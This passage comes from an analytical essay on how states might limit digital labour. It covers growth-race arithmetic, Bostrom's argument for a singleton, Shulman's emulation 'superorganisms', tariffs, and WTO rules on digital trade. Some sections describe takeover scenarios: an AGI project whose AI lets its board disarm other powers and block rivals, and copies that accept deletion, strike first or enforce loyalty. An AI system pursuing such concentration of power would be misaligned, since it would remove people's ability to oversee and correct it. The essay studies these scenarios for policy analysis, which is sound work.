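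The main obstacle to applying California's example to digital labour is that California regulated a product. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border, but can't tell from a contract whether it was drafted by a rested lawyer or a digital copy that never stops. Rules about production methods are harder to check, and world trade law gives governments less room to exclude goods for breaking them. Such rules do spread occasionally. Greenhill and colleagues cite research showing that exporters adopted a voluntary environmental management standard when it was common among their customers. Some protections for digital minds could also be built into the product. If a large market admitted only software able to refuse a task, vendors might find it easiest to sell that version everywhere. But whoever runs the software would still decide how many hours it rests.

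The human evidence calls for caution for two further reasons. The index in the 2011 working paper leaves out minimum wages and working conditions, which are what a limit on digital labour would address. Moving a factory also takes years, whereas a digital workforce can move as soon as hardware is available across the border.

### How fast a small state could overtake the rest

A restrictive state can survive losing some clients and investors, but a neighbour that outgrows it is more dangerous. If the neighbour's economy becomes ten times as large as the restrictive state's and it spends 2% of its output on its armed forces, the restrictive state must spend 20% of its own output to match it. This is true even if the two do not trade. According to the introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview, a country that delays joining an AI boom could end up disempowered by rivals whose economies have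 grown to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times the size of its own.

How long this takes is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the permissive state begins with 1% of world output. Everyone else together produces 99 times as much, and 99 is about 2 multiplied by itself 6.6 times, so the state has to gain 6.6 doublings on the rest to match them. If it doubles every P years and they double every R years, it gains 1/P − 1/R doublings a year. The time it needs is

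T = 6.6 / (1/P − 1/R)

| The permissive state doubles every | The rest of the world doubles every | Time to match the rest combined |
|---|---|---|
| month | 15 years | under 7 months |
| year | 20 years | about 7 years |
| 5 years | 20 years | about 44 years |
| 10 years | 20 years | about 130 years |

Assadi offers Britain as a precedent. The industrial revolution raised its share of world output from about 1% to about 15% and turned it from a politically marginal country into a leading military power. That was a gain of about 4.1 doublings over generations.

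The argument's strength depends on which row of the table is realistic. In seven months, other governments would barely have time to agree on what was happening, but in 44 years they could copy the permissive state's methods, form alliances against it, or repeal their own limits and later restore them.

Forecasts of growth from AI cover most of this range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, in which economists at Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek expected it to add 2.8. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* collects much higher figures from people in the AI industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has suggested growth of 10–15% a year, the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas 100%. If the rest of the world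 grew by 3.5% a year, a permissive state growing 1.5 points faster would need about 320 years to catch up. At 15% growth it would need about 44 years, at 30% about 20, and at 100% about 7.

Even these times are too short for many kinds of limit, because restrictive states would use digital labour as well. The time needed to catch up with them depends on how much their rules slow their growth. If the rest of the world adopted rules that slowed its growth by a tenth, it would double nine times while the permissive state doubled ten times. The permissive state would then need 66 years to catch up if it doubled every year, or five and a half years if it doubled every month. The eight-hour rule is much harsher, because it cuts each machine's working time to a third. If growth slowed in proportion, the permissive state would catch up in about ten years with yearly doubling, or ten months with monthly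 doubling.

Accelerating growth would also make a head start more valuable. If two states follow the same growth path six months apart, the leader's economy is about 6% larger while economies double every six years, but 64 times as large once they double every month. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, written for the research group Forethought, Davidson (2025) concludes that after AGI (AI able to do nearly all human work), the leading country could come to produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. According to Forethought's summary, this would happen only if the country tried hard to achieve it. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would intervene by force.

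Countries that are behind normally catch up by copying the leader. In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argued that this could stop working once AI systems did all the sensitive research, because no human would be left to leak the results or spy. The commenter thought even a small nation could then outgrow everyone else if it had a sizeable head start and the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

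### What could slow it down

To double every month, an economy would have to build all its own parts at that speed. The 80,000 Hours introduction suggests that a machine economy might copy itself every few months, and says this may be conservative because some complex living things copy themselves in days. This shows that fast copying is possible in nature, but living things assemble themselves from a few common nutrients, while a chip plant needs equipment and materials from many countries. A state with 1% of world output is unlikely to make all of these itself. Even if it could grow without foreign customers, it would still need foreign suppliers, especially of chips.

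Energy and land also limit what a permissive state can produce. Shulman puts humanity's energy use at about 10^13 watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10^17. Capturing 5% of that sunlight would yield roughly 20 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. If output keeps needing as much energy as it does now, a state that produced as much as today's whole world would need half a million square kilometres of collectors, about the area of Spain. Singapore would collect about 15 billion watts if panels covered all its land. That could run about 70 million of the digital lawyers in the example, at 200 watts each, but it is only around 0.15% of the world's present energy use. More efficient machines, nuclear plants, or panels at sea or in orbit would relax this limit. Still, a large permissive state looks much more threatening than a small one.

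The introduction to the interview describes waste heat as the hardest limit to engineer around, since a planet that makes more heat than it can radiate away becomes uninhabitable. Going from 10^13 watts to the 10^16 that Shulman's 5% would supply takes about ten doublings. Waste heat would end a boom on Earth, but too late to help the restrictive states, because a country that started at 1% could overtake them well before then. The restrictive states would also suffer from the heat, even though they had not had the growth that caused it.

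A permissive state could keep growing even if its home market were small and foreign markets were closed to it. A few million people can't consume what billions of digital workers produce, so the state would have to turn its output into more machines. Ordinary investors would ask who was going to buy anything, but a government that wanted power might not care whether anyone did.

Finally, output may grow more slowly than computing. Shulman estimates that each doubling of the world's computing has historically brought only about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, because computers could do only a small part of the economy's work. He expects the ratio to reach one or more as AI becomes able to replace people generally. The 44-year case assumes that the ratio stays at a fifth and that a state's output follows the same rule, so doubling its computing every year would double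 its output only every five years.

### Loosening before the loss

Bostrom points out that powers which expect to be outcompeted may give up practices that hold them back even before anyone has overtaken them, so changes that would otherwise take a long time happen at once. This can happen without trade or a real threat. Davies and Vadlamannati make a similar point about investment. If politicians believe that companies avoid strict labour standards, that belief alone can start a race, even if it is wrong.

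Arguments of this type already appear in AI policy. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes how the industrial revolution put industrialising nations ahead of the rest, and lists deregulation among the foundations of American dominance in AI. This is weak evidence that foreign competition is already loosening limits, because an administration that favours deregulation in general would favour it in AI even without a foreign rival.

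Countries also have very few limits to loosen. As of October 2026, no country appears to have a law that caps the number of digital workers, guarantees them pay or rest, or forbids deleting them for their own sake. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose to people. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 moved away from protecting digital workers by passing laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Every country is therefore currently permissive, and a regulatory race over digital minds would mostly consist of countries not passing protections.

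Such "regulatory chill" is hard to detect. Esty and Geradin thought it impossible to prove, since one would have to measure "the bell that does not ring". Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi, who quote them, checked whether countries improve their labour practices after their rivals do, which would suggest that fear of those rivals had been holding them back. They found no sign of this. Nobody can run the same test on digital minds until some state has acted. For now, a simpler explanation for the lack of laws is that nobody knows whether today's systems have any experiences to protect, and hardly any voters are asking for such laws.

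### Costly rules that survive

States often keep expensive rules without losing out to competitors, although the whole argument assumes otherwise. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. These countries could have more energy and less illness from pollution if they relaxed the restrictions, but the restrictions have lasted, and no rival has caused these countries to collapse. He admits that the example is controversial and expects that most readers can think of their own.

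Assadi doubts that this tolerance will last, because it depends on two things that could change. First, income per head is now far above subsistence, so countries can afford costly rules. If growth ever reached a limit, population could use up this surplus, as Malthus argued. Second, technology has been changing so quickly that no set of practices has had time to displace all the others before conditions changed again. If technology settles down, selection will have time to eliminate the less competitive practices.

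Digital labour would affect these two reasons differently. Free copying could use up the surplus within months, even before growth reached any limit. But an AI boom would presumably speed up technological change, and by Assadi's reasoning this would protect inefficient rules while the boom lasted.

The comparison with nuclear power also leaves out how losses compound. Expensive electricity might leave a country 1% poorer than it could have been, and it could stay that way for a century without coming to harm. But when a rule slows down the machines that build other machines, the loss grows with every doubling. Two states might start at the same size, with one growing a tenth more slowly because of its rules. If waste heat stops growth after the faster state has doubled ten times, the slower one will have doubled nine times and be half as large. Many countries live safely beside a neighbour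 twice their size. But under the eight-hour rule, which would cut growth to a third of the speed, the neighbour would be about a hundred times as large.

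## The argument that only a singleton can hold the limits

A government can keep a costly limit on digital labour as long as its rivals do not get too far ahead. In his 2004 essay, Bostrom argued that in the long run they will, so only a singleton could keep such limits in place for good. His argument has four premises:

1. Unchecked competition among digital minds leads to a terrible outcome.
2. A state that limits this competition inside its borders produces less than it could.
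3. States that produce more eventually crowd out the states with limits, or make them give the limits up.
4. Only a world order with no outside competitors escapes this selection between states.

Besides pay, Bostrom was concerned with protecting what he called "eudaemonic" agents, conscious minds that still spend time on friendship, music and other things they value for their own sake. If human wages collapsed while digital minds lived well, his argument alone would not show that a singleton was needed.

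### The outcome without limits

Bostrom argues only that if unchecked competition would lead to something like his mindless modules or endless drudgery, a singleton is the remedy. He also challenges the most natural reason for optimism, that evolution has so far produced ever more intelligent and conscious life. Even if life had died out on 99.9% of inhabited planets before anyone could think about the matter, everyone able to look back would live on one of the remaining planets and see a record of progress like ours. We can therefore infer little from that record about the odds of such progress. This is a good reason to be unsure about the future, but not to think a bad outcome more likely than a good one.

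To avoid a bad outcome, people might try to stop ruthlessly efficient minds from appearing. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, because a computer can check each copy against the original before running it. But minds also change as they learn, acquire new abilities and combine with others, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could foresee all the results. Preventing all such changes might require a static society that allowed no experiments. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure, and he sees no ethical way to make them disappear. He concludes that society would have to use laws, taxes and subsidies to change which minds prosper.

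Bostrom gives three reasons why a free market might fail to sustain flourishing minds, even though people who value them could pay for them. More efficient competitors might rob these minds, or get governments to pass laws that favour the robbers. Values might drift over the generations. And even if a million people wanted such minds to exist in the distant future, each would spend the money on something else, knowing that one contribution makes almost no difference. A national government could deal with all three problems inside its borders, so they become global problems only if competition between states makes national remedies fail.

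### How much a limit costs

The argument concerns only limits that cause a loss, so much depends on the size of that loss. Bostrom would keep the loss fairly small by leaving most of the economy to whichever minds are most efficient and protecting only enough of the economy for flourishing minds to live in. He even allows that property-owning robots without experiences could leave flourishing minds better off, if the robots added more resources than they took.

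Suppose a state's limits slow its growth by a hundredth. After ten doublings, roughly the most that waste heat might allow on Earth, the state would be about 7% smaller than a rival that started at the same size. The rival would be twice as large only after a hundred doublings, when its economy would have grown by a factor of about 10^30. Limits that slow growth this little could survive on Earth indefinitely.

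Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest if the limits are harsh or if people settle space. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out that even within our solar system, most resources lie beyond Earth, and that a society with access to them could quickly dwarf one without.

### Selection between states

Bostrom claims without hedging that productive states would win. He says that states with limits would become marginal, die out or abandon their limits, but these are very different outcomes. A marginal state still has its limits, although they protect a shrinking share of the world's minds. Selection is also cruder among states than among copies, because there are only about 200 states, they rarely die out, and they do not reproduce. The permissive states would have to prevail by outgrowing the others, conquering them or being imitated,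 and a state that could defend itself with few resources might withstand all three.

The same essay gives a further reason for doubt. Bostrom thinks the less efficient, flourishing minds would not necessarily lose a general war for resources, because minds can form alliances, unlike plants and animals competing for the same niche. Advanced minds might even be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance. Rival coalitions would then bid for members, and flourishing minds that struck a good deal with the eventual winner would be safe for ever.

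Inefficient agents can survive competition if they bargain well, and presumably inefficient states could too. But Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour that ends in a singleton anyway, since a permanent alliance able to enforce basic laws on its members would itself be one.

### An order without outside competitors

A singleton would have no rivals to outgrow it, but competition could start again inside it. Bostrom accepts that it would have to prevent any internal group from growing strong enough to overturn its constitution. Space makes this harder, because colonists many light years away could begin to compete with the centre and with each other. He suggests giving every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and making sure any offspring share it. If nobody knew how to do that, the singleton could postpone settlement until someone did. He describes all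 this as fundamentally a technical problem, but nobody has solved it.

Whether *only* a singleton could escape selection between states depends on what counts as a singleton. Bostrom's examples in 2004 included a stable alliance of leading powers. His later note on the concept adds that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same values, they would together form a singleton, even if nobody had planned it. Along with the moral code described earlier, these are three forms of singleton without a world government.

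Suppose the United States, China and the European Union agreed to cap the number of digital workers and could make every other country comply. Their agreement would be an ordinary treaty if any of them could leave at will. If they could bind themselves permanently and put down any challenge, they would form a singleton, even if each kept its own parliament, courts and police.

Bostrom's premises, even if all true, therefore support only the claim that the world needs *some* arrangement of this kind. To show that it needs a world government, someone would also have to show that permanent alliances, moral codes and shared values would all fail. Bostrom does not try to show this, and at one point he states his conclusion even more weakly, saying that long-term control of evolution requires global coordination.

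The weaker conclusion is still demanding, because past alliances have depended on their members continuing to want them. Bostrom treats what anyone should do now as a separate question, since creating a singleton could reduce some risks and increase others. He thinks one will probably form eventually, and cites the long trend from bands of foragers to city-states, nation states and international bodies. That trend is some evidence that political units will keep getting larger, but not that the largest would choose to limit digital labour.

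### Permits, bonds, taxes and bans

To explore what rules an authority would need to limit copying, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. Some people would create enormous numbers of children they could not support, which would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Societies would probably respond by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs, or by issuing a limited number of permits. They argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with this ability, they may be acceptable for digital minds as well.

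A bond works like the endowment discussed earlier, so the number of copies can keep rising as long as somebody can pay. A permit system caps the number, which raises the price of digital labour, but the copies may gain nothing. The digital lawyer in the earlier example costs $3,175 a year to run. If permits are scarce enough for an hour of legal work to sell for $1, a copy that works every hour of the year brings in $8,760, or $5,585 more than it costs to run. A firm that holds the permit can keep all of that surplus and leave the copy at subsistence. The copy benefits only if it owns its permit or the law also sets its pay.

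Bostrom would rather tax than ban minds that have given up experience or enjoyment for efficiency. Suppose the lawyer is conscious and costs $0.36 an hour, while a system of mindless modules can draft contracts for $0.30 an hour and do bookkeeping for $0.05. A ban on modules would make bookkeeping about seven times as expensive. A tax of $0.10 an hour would raise the modules' price for drafting to $0.40, so clients would hire the lawyer instead. Their price for bookkeeping would rise only to $0.15, so they would keep that work. The government could use the revenue to subsidize conscious minds. Bostrom would ban only the most dangerous types, such as minds hostile to human values.

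A singleton could stop clients from avoiding the tax by sending work abroad, but its tax office would still have to know which systems are conscious, and Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge considerable disagreement about how to tell. The office could tax modular designs instead, but it might then tax some conscious systems and exempt some undivided minds that are not conscious.

Copying would disrupt elections too. Bostrom and Shulman write that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote. They had already suggested that people who copy themselves might share their vote with the copies. Someone who made 999 copies would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each copy, so nobody could win an election by copying. The rule is easy to defend on the day of copying, when all thousand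 think alike, but it would be much harder after 30 years of separate lives, when a thousand different people would still share one vote.

Bostrom and Shulman would also regulate the creation of AIs to ensure that the minds created have adequately good lives, since the firms and states that make them may lack a parent's sympathy. They do not think a mind's consent is enough, because if there is a market for compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. This directly challenges Hanson's story, in which the contract lawyer's willingness to be copied is enough. The regulation would reach far into private life, because the authorities would have to know what happens on privately owned computers.

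Bostrom and Shulman offer these proposals very tentatively and say that they are not ready to endorse them officially. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* criticizes some of them as too conservative and too anthropomorphic, as if the two had adapted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic categories would not survive. This matters for any rule that depends on counting minds, because if minds rent modules from one another, as in Bostrom's scenario, there may be no definite number of copies to license. Regulators could license computing power instead, but that would not tell them about the living conditions of the minds running on it.

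### Yudkowsky, Hanson and Alexander

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended singletons in a blog debate with Hanson, in a post titled *Singletons Rule OK* (30 November 2008). According to the summary in LessWrong's rerun of the post, he held that it is possible to create a singleton that won't do nasty things, and that such a singleton may be better than a world of many agents who compete for resources and can protect themselves only by constant defence and deterrence.

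Bostrom's argument fails if some looser arrangement can hold the limits. Yudkowsky's claim could still be true then, because a world of armed rivals might still be worse than a benevolent singleton. But his claim requires that somebody be able to build a benevolent singleton, which Bostrom's conditional argument does not assume.

One reader of the post suspected that the dispute was partly about population ethics. Hanson seemed to care about total well-being and Yudkowsky about the average. If competition would produce far more lives than a singleton that restricted the population, someone who cares about the total might prefer competition, even if each life were poorer. On that view, the outcome Bostrom fears might not be terrible, and there would be no need for limits or for a singleton to hold them.

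The essayist Scott Alexander named this kind of competition Moloch in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), after the god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice their children. He proposes a "gardener", a superintelligent AI that would stop competition from destroying everything else people value. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, two members of a discussion group debate whether a world government would be the next best option. One of them thinks so, and would forbid the settlement of other planets until such a government existed, because the speed of light would otherwise split humanity into factions that nobody could control. He then notices that enforcing the ban would itself require a world government.

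The other objects that large organisations decay without competition, so a government with no rivals would become corrupt and incompetent. A commenter replies that internal politics keeps the United States government stable, and that the government would be much the same if no foreign government could compete with it. Neither offers data. If the objection is right, the absence of rivals would remove both the pressure to drop the limits and the pressure to enforce them well. The objector prefers a coordinating body above smaller states that compete fiercely in other respects. If that body could overrule the states, Bostrom would call it a singleton.

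### Copies that act as one agent

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, by analogy with an ant colony.

A superorganism's main advantage is that it can delete members without resistance. An employer could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would work while tired or bored, and Shulman estimates that output on tasks under an hour might rise severalfold. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Because the copies share an aim, they would not flood the market with unlicensed duplicates, so the group could recover the cost of its experiments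 without relying on courts.

This requires minds that have little objection to being deleted. Shulman thinks some people already have suitable views. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. The survey did not ask whether she survives if she is deleted while a copy of her carries on. But a soldier willing to die for her country might accept even that kind of deletion if other copies could take up her commitments.

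Superorganisms would also be dangerous enemies. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would be deterred because each would face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism might attack because it could replace its losses as soon as it had built new hardware. Permissive states could therefore prevail by force as well as by growth, and Shulman concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate unless a singleton controlled the process.

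Yet the same abilities would make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one trusted mind, and replace each copy with a fresh one before its loyalties changed. It could assign one such official to every resident. Two governments that distrusted each other could enforce a treaty with joint teams of their own copies, and Shulman thinks that enough of these agreements could create a global singleton. The singleton might uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. Shulman would try to shape the character of the earliest emulations, because competition might change the emulations' values before they formed a singleton.

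Hanson rejected most of this in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that successful organisations enforce shared values much more on a small scale, as in a firm or a team, than on a large one, as in a nation, and he saw no reason for emulations to be very different. A mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it, and parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may come to want different things. If every worker is a short-lived copy of one central mind, the group loses much of what its members learn, because there may be no easy way to merge their experience. Property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an agreement made before a copy's creation could provide for its life to end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. Hanson feared that an "obsession with making a god to rule us all" had distracted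 Shulman from how emulations would really live.

Hanson's reply is persuasive against the idea that evolution leads to one mind running everything. It is less effective against Shulman's treaty route, in which several superorganisms keep different values and monitor each other. Contracts need an enforcer, and there isn't one between sovereign states. Hanson's less demanding methods could coordinate workers within a country, but he doesn't show how a restrictive country would hold a permissive one to a limit.

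### A singleton that nobody planned

A single authority might arise for reasons unrelated to digital labour. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one by default. The project would have to decide whom its AI obeys, and the obvious choice would be its own governing board. If the AI then quickly improved itself to far beyond human abilities, the board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. The board would then decide whether to share its power.

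By its own account, the note is speculative and unfinished. An AI project could become a singleton only if AI progress were very fast, long-lasting and concentrated in one place. Other countries might prevent this by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment until the project gave them access to its AI. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its own government could take it over. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, since it might control the whole chip supply chain.

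The first country to build AGI might be a permissive state, and its lack of limits on digital workers might have helped it win. But if it then had no rivals, whether it adopted limits would depend on what its rulers wanted.

Forethought tentatively concludes that such a project would be better led by several democratic governments than by a company or one state, so that no single leader could take control. It considers including every country less important, because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These answers are a poor guide to how a world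 assembly would vote, but they are a reason not to assume that wider membership would make the project more democratic.

Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the vote, so that it couldn't gain votes by copying digital citizens. Suppose two members have 100 million citizens each, and one of them creates 900 million digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, that country's share of the vote would rise from half to 91%. Members would therefore race to create citizens, which would recreate within the singleton the kind of competition it was supposed to end. Larger countries would get larger shares, because under one country, one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States.

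Forethought concedes that fixed shares could eventually become very unfair. In the example, each citizen of the larger country would have a tenth of the voice of a citizen of the smaller one. The note separately recommends making the whole arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Members could then correct the shares, but the country that had stopped growing would have a strong reason to refuse.

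## Tariffs and bans on foreign digital labour

A government can restrict imports of digital labour without the cooperation of other governments. If a neighbouring state lets firms copy digital workers freely, a restrictive state can tax the work of those copies when its own residents buy it, or ban it altogether. This is the least ambitious alternative to a singleton. Governments already impose roughly similar tariffs on steel and bans on seal fur, so there is some experience to judge it by.

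### How trade carries wages across a border

Suppose a human engineer at home costs $30 an hour and an equally good digital engineer abroad costs $2 (both figures are invented). The foreign engineer's drawings arrive in seconds, and few clients will pay $30 for what they can get for $2. The price of the work becomes the same in both countries, and a human in either country can earn no more than that price for doing it.

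Banning imports of digital design work would not protect wages at home if goods made with that work could still be imported. Suppose a machine tool needs $1,000 of materials and 100 hours of design, and a permissive state can make it for $1,200. A domestic manufacturer that has to match that price has $200 left for design, or $2 an hour, the same wage as in the permissive state.

Paul Samuelson showed in 1948 that free trade in goods can bring wages in two countries to the same level even if no workers move, a result economists call factor-price equalisation. His proof requires that both countries use the same technology and keep making the same goods, and that trade costs nothing. Real countries have never met these conditions, and a Swiss engineer still earns many times what an Indian one does. Digital labour would come closer to meeting them, because identical copies of a digital worker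 work equally well in either country.

Even so, wages would not equalise immediately. A small permissive state can't supply the whole world while hardware is scarce, so its prices will stay high until the shortage eases. Much human work, such as cutting hair, must also be done locally. People who lose design jobs can move into such work, though the added competition will lower pay there.

A tariff or ban interrupts the race to the bottom by keeping the price of digital labour higher at home than abroad. It protects human wages only if the state also limits digital workers at home. If any domestic firm can run the same digital engineer for $2, a duty on foreign ones only changes where the computers are located. A domestic limit, in turn, needs a barrier to keep work from moving abroad. For example, *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* (Bramwell, 2026) describes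 a US Senate proposal for an excise tax on data centres. On its own, such a tax gives clients a reason to rent computing abroad, and a charge at the border would remove that reason.

### A tariff that rises as the price falls

To bring foreign digital work up to the human price, the tariff has to be

t = h / c − 1

where h is the hourly cost of human work and c is the hourly price of the digital worker abroad.

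| Price of a digital hour abroad | Tariff needed to reach $30 | Duty on each hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 1,400% | $28.00 |
| $1.00 | 2,900% | $29.00 |
| $0.36 | about 8,200% | $29.64 |
| $0.10 | 29,900% | $29.90 |

A fixed tariff of 1,400% protects a country's engineers only until the foreign price drops. If that price falls to $1 an hour, the work costs a client $15 with the duty paid, and the human engineer who charges $30 is out of a job again. A fixed duty of $30 an hour would always be high enough, but officials would have to define an hour, since software running at ten times human speed does ten hours' work in one. Under either method, a tariff high enough to protect engineers stops clients from importing work that a person at home can do for $30 an hour, so it raises no revenue from that work and is effectively a ban.

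A tariff that only offsets a rule about the treatment of digital workers could stay at the same rate as machines improve, whereas a tariff that protects human wages has to keep rising. Under the eight-hour rule in the earlier example, an hour of a rested copy's work costs three times as much as an hour from a copy that never stops, so a duty of 200% makes up the difference. The same duty would still do so if hardware fell to a tenth of its present price, because both costs would fall together.

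### What clients and exporters pay

If clients in the restrictive state buy a billion hours of design work a year from people at $30 an hour, they pay $28 billion more than the same work would cost from abroad at $2 an hour. They also go without work that they would have bought at the lower price. If they would have bought three billion hours at $2, and demand rises in a straight line as the price falls, the missing two billion hours cost them another $28 billion in lost benefits. Protection therefore costs clients a total of $56 billion a year, while the designers earn $30 billion.

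The government could instead let the work in, tax away the $28 billion that clients save on the original billion hours, and give it to the designers. They would receive 93% of their old pay without having to work, or 97% if the foreign work cost $1 an hour. The case for protection must then depend on something other than income. For example, workers who can strike have bargaining power that people on an allowance lack, and voters may trust a tariff more than a promise of payments.

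A tariff does not help exporters, who must still compete with foreign manufacturers in other countries. The domestic machine tool costs $4,000 and the foreign one $1,200, so the domestic manufacturer would need a subsidy of $2,800 per machine to match the foreign price, and world trade rules forbid subsidies that depend on exporting goods. The government could instead let manufacturers use foreign digital designers for exported machines, much as many governments refund the duty on imported parts in exported goods. This would save the export business, but it would not save the jobs of the domestic designers who work on exported machines.

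### Costinot and Werning on robots and imports

Trade economists have asked how high such taxes should be if the aim is to help low-paid workers at the least cost to everybody else. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) analyses robots and imports in the same way. A robot maker turns other goods into machines, a trader turns exports into imports, and both change what firms will pay for different kinds of human work. A foreign digital worker would be both a robot and an import.

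If a government could compensate each loser individually, without distorting anyone's decisions, the best tax on robots and imports would be zero. Real governments tax income because they cannot observe skill. Someone able to earn $100 an hour can choose to work little and pay the tax of a low earner, and the wider the gap in hourly pay, the fewer hours she has to work to do so. Machines that widen wage gaps therefore make it harder to redistribute money through the income tax. Costinot and Werning would charge the buyers of machines for that harm. Under their baseline assumptions, their formula amounts to

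t = sum over wage groups of: τ × (group's earnings / total spending on machines) × ε / (1 + ε) × g

Here τ is the group's marginal income tax rate, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to pay (they use 0.5). The last term, g, is the percentage by which a 1% increase in machines widens the relative wage gap at that point in the distribution.

They applied the formula to American evidence on industrial robots and Chinese imports. The working paper's baseline gives a tax of 4.28% on robots and 0.07% on the imports. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports ranges of 1% to 3.7% and 0.03% to 0.11% from the published version. The tariff is smaller because each dollar spent on imports widened wage gaps much less than each dollar spent on robots. A given percentage increase in either widened the gaps by about the same amount, but Americans spent about nine times as much on Chinese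 imports as on robots. Werning told Dizikes that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

The best tax can also fall as machines improve. In a simplified version of the model, better machines increase inequality, but each additional machine adds less to it, so the tax on each falls. By contrast, the protective tariff in the table rises as machines improve. Costinot and Werning find much larger taxes only when the government cannot adjust its income tax. In their simulation, the best policy then ranges from a subsidy of about 11% to a tax of about 126%, depending on how much weight the government gives to the poorest. Even 126% is less than a tenth of 1,400%, and reforming the income tax would do far more good.

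These estimates are a poor guide to taxing digital labour, because the formula compares workers only with each other. If digital workers cut every human wage by the same proportion, g is zero and so is the tax, even though everyone who works for a living is poorer. The model also has no one living on profits from machines, because competition leaves the robot makers with none. Yet the race in human wages is largely a shift of income from workers to owners. Costinot and Werning acknowledge in a footnote that the first owners of robots could enjoy a windfall, and that it might then be best to tax that wealth at close to confiscatory rates. Such a tax would fall on owners and would not keep foreign work out.

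### Taxing work that arrives as a file

Customs officers can inspect a shipping container more easily than a digital engineer's drawings, which cross the border as one encrypted file among billions. From 1998, members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) also repeatedly agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. That commitment lapsed on 30 March 2026, after ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, failed to extend it. The WTO's General Council took no decision on it in October, as McLoone (2026) reported in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. No multilateral commitment now prevents such duties, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*.

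The practical effect of the lapse is limited. At the same meeting, 66 members accounting for about 70% of world trade agreed to start applying a separate agreement on electronic commerce among themselves, and PwC (2026) notes that it keeps the ban on duties. By October it had 67 participants, although Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026) reports that their bid for WTO recognition is blocked. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects little immediate effect from the lapse, partly because governments need time to set up ways to collect the duties. The promise had lapsed once before, from 1999 to 2001.

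Even under the old promise not to charge customs duties, a state could tax digital labour if the tax fell equally on domestic and foreign work. A state that broke WTO rules could also delay the consequences, because the WTO's appeals body has been unable to function since 2019. A government that loses a case can appeal "into the void", which stops the ruling from taking effect. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 such appeals.

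Tax collectors would find it easier to track payments for foreign digital work than the files workers send. The Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act, which Senator Bernie Moreno introduced in September 2025, would put a 25% excise tax on payments from American businesses to foreign persons for services that benefit consumers in the United States. A column in Bloomberg Government's *Week in Insights* (2025) called the bill "functionally a service-sector tariff". According to McDermott's *HIRE Act would significantly impact outsourcing payments* (2025), opponents blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent, and it remains a proposal.

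A 25% tax would raise the price of the $2 engineer to $2.50. That might matter to a call centre whose foreign staff cost slightly less than American staff, but it would not protect a $30 job from a $2 copy. Closing that gap would take a rate of 1,400%, which would make avoidance far more profitable. A foreign vendor could include the work free with another product, or open an American subsidiary and charge it a few cents for work that the subsidiary sells for dollars. Leddy's *Outsourcing Bill Catches Tax Community's Attention* quotes the bill as also covering any "labor or services" from a foreign person. It would therefore tax a human programmer in Bangalore at the same rate as a copy.

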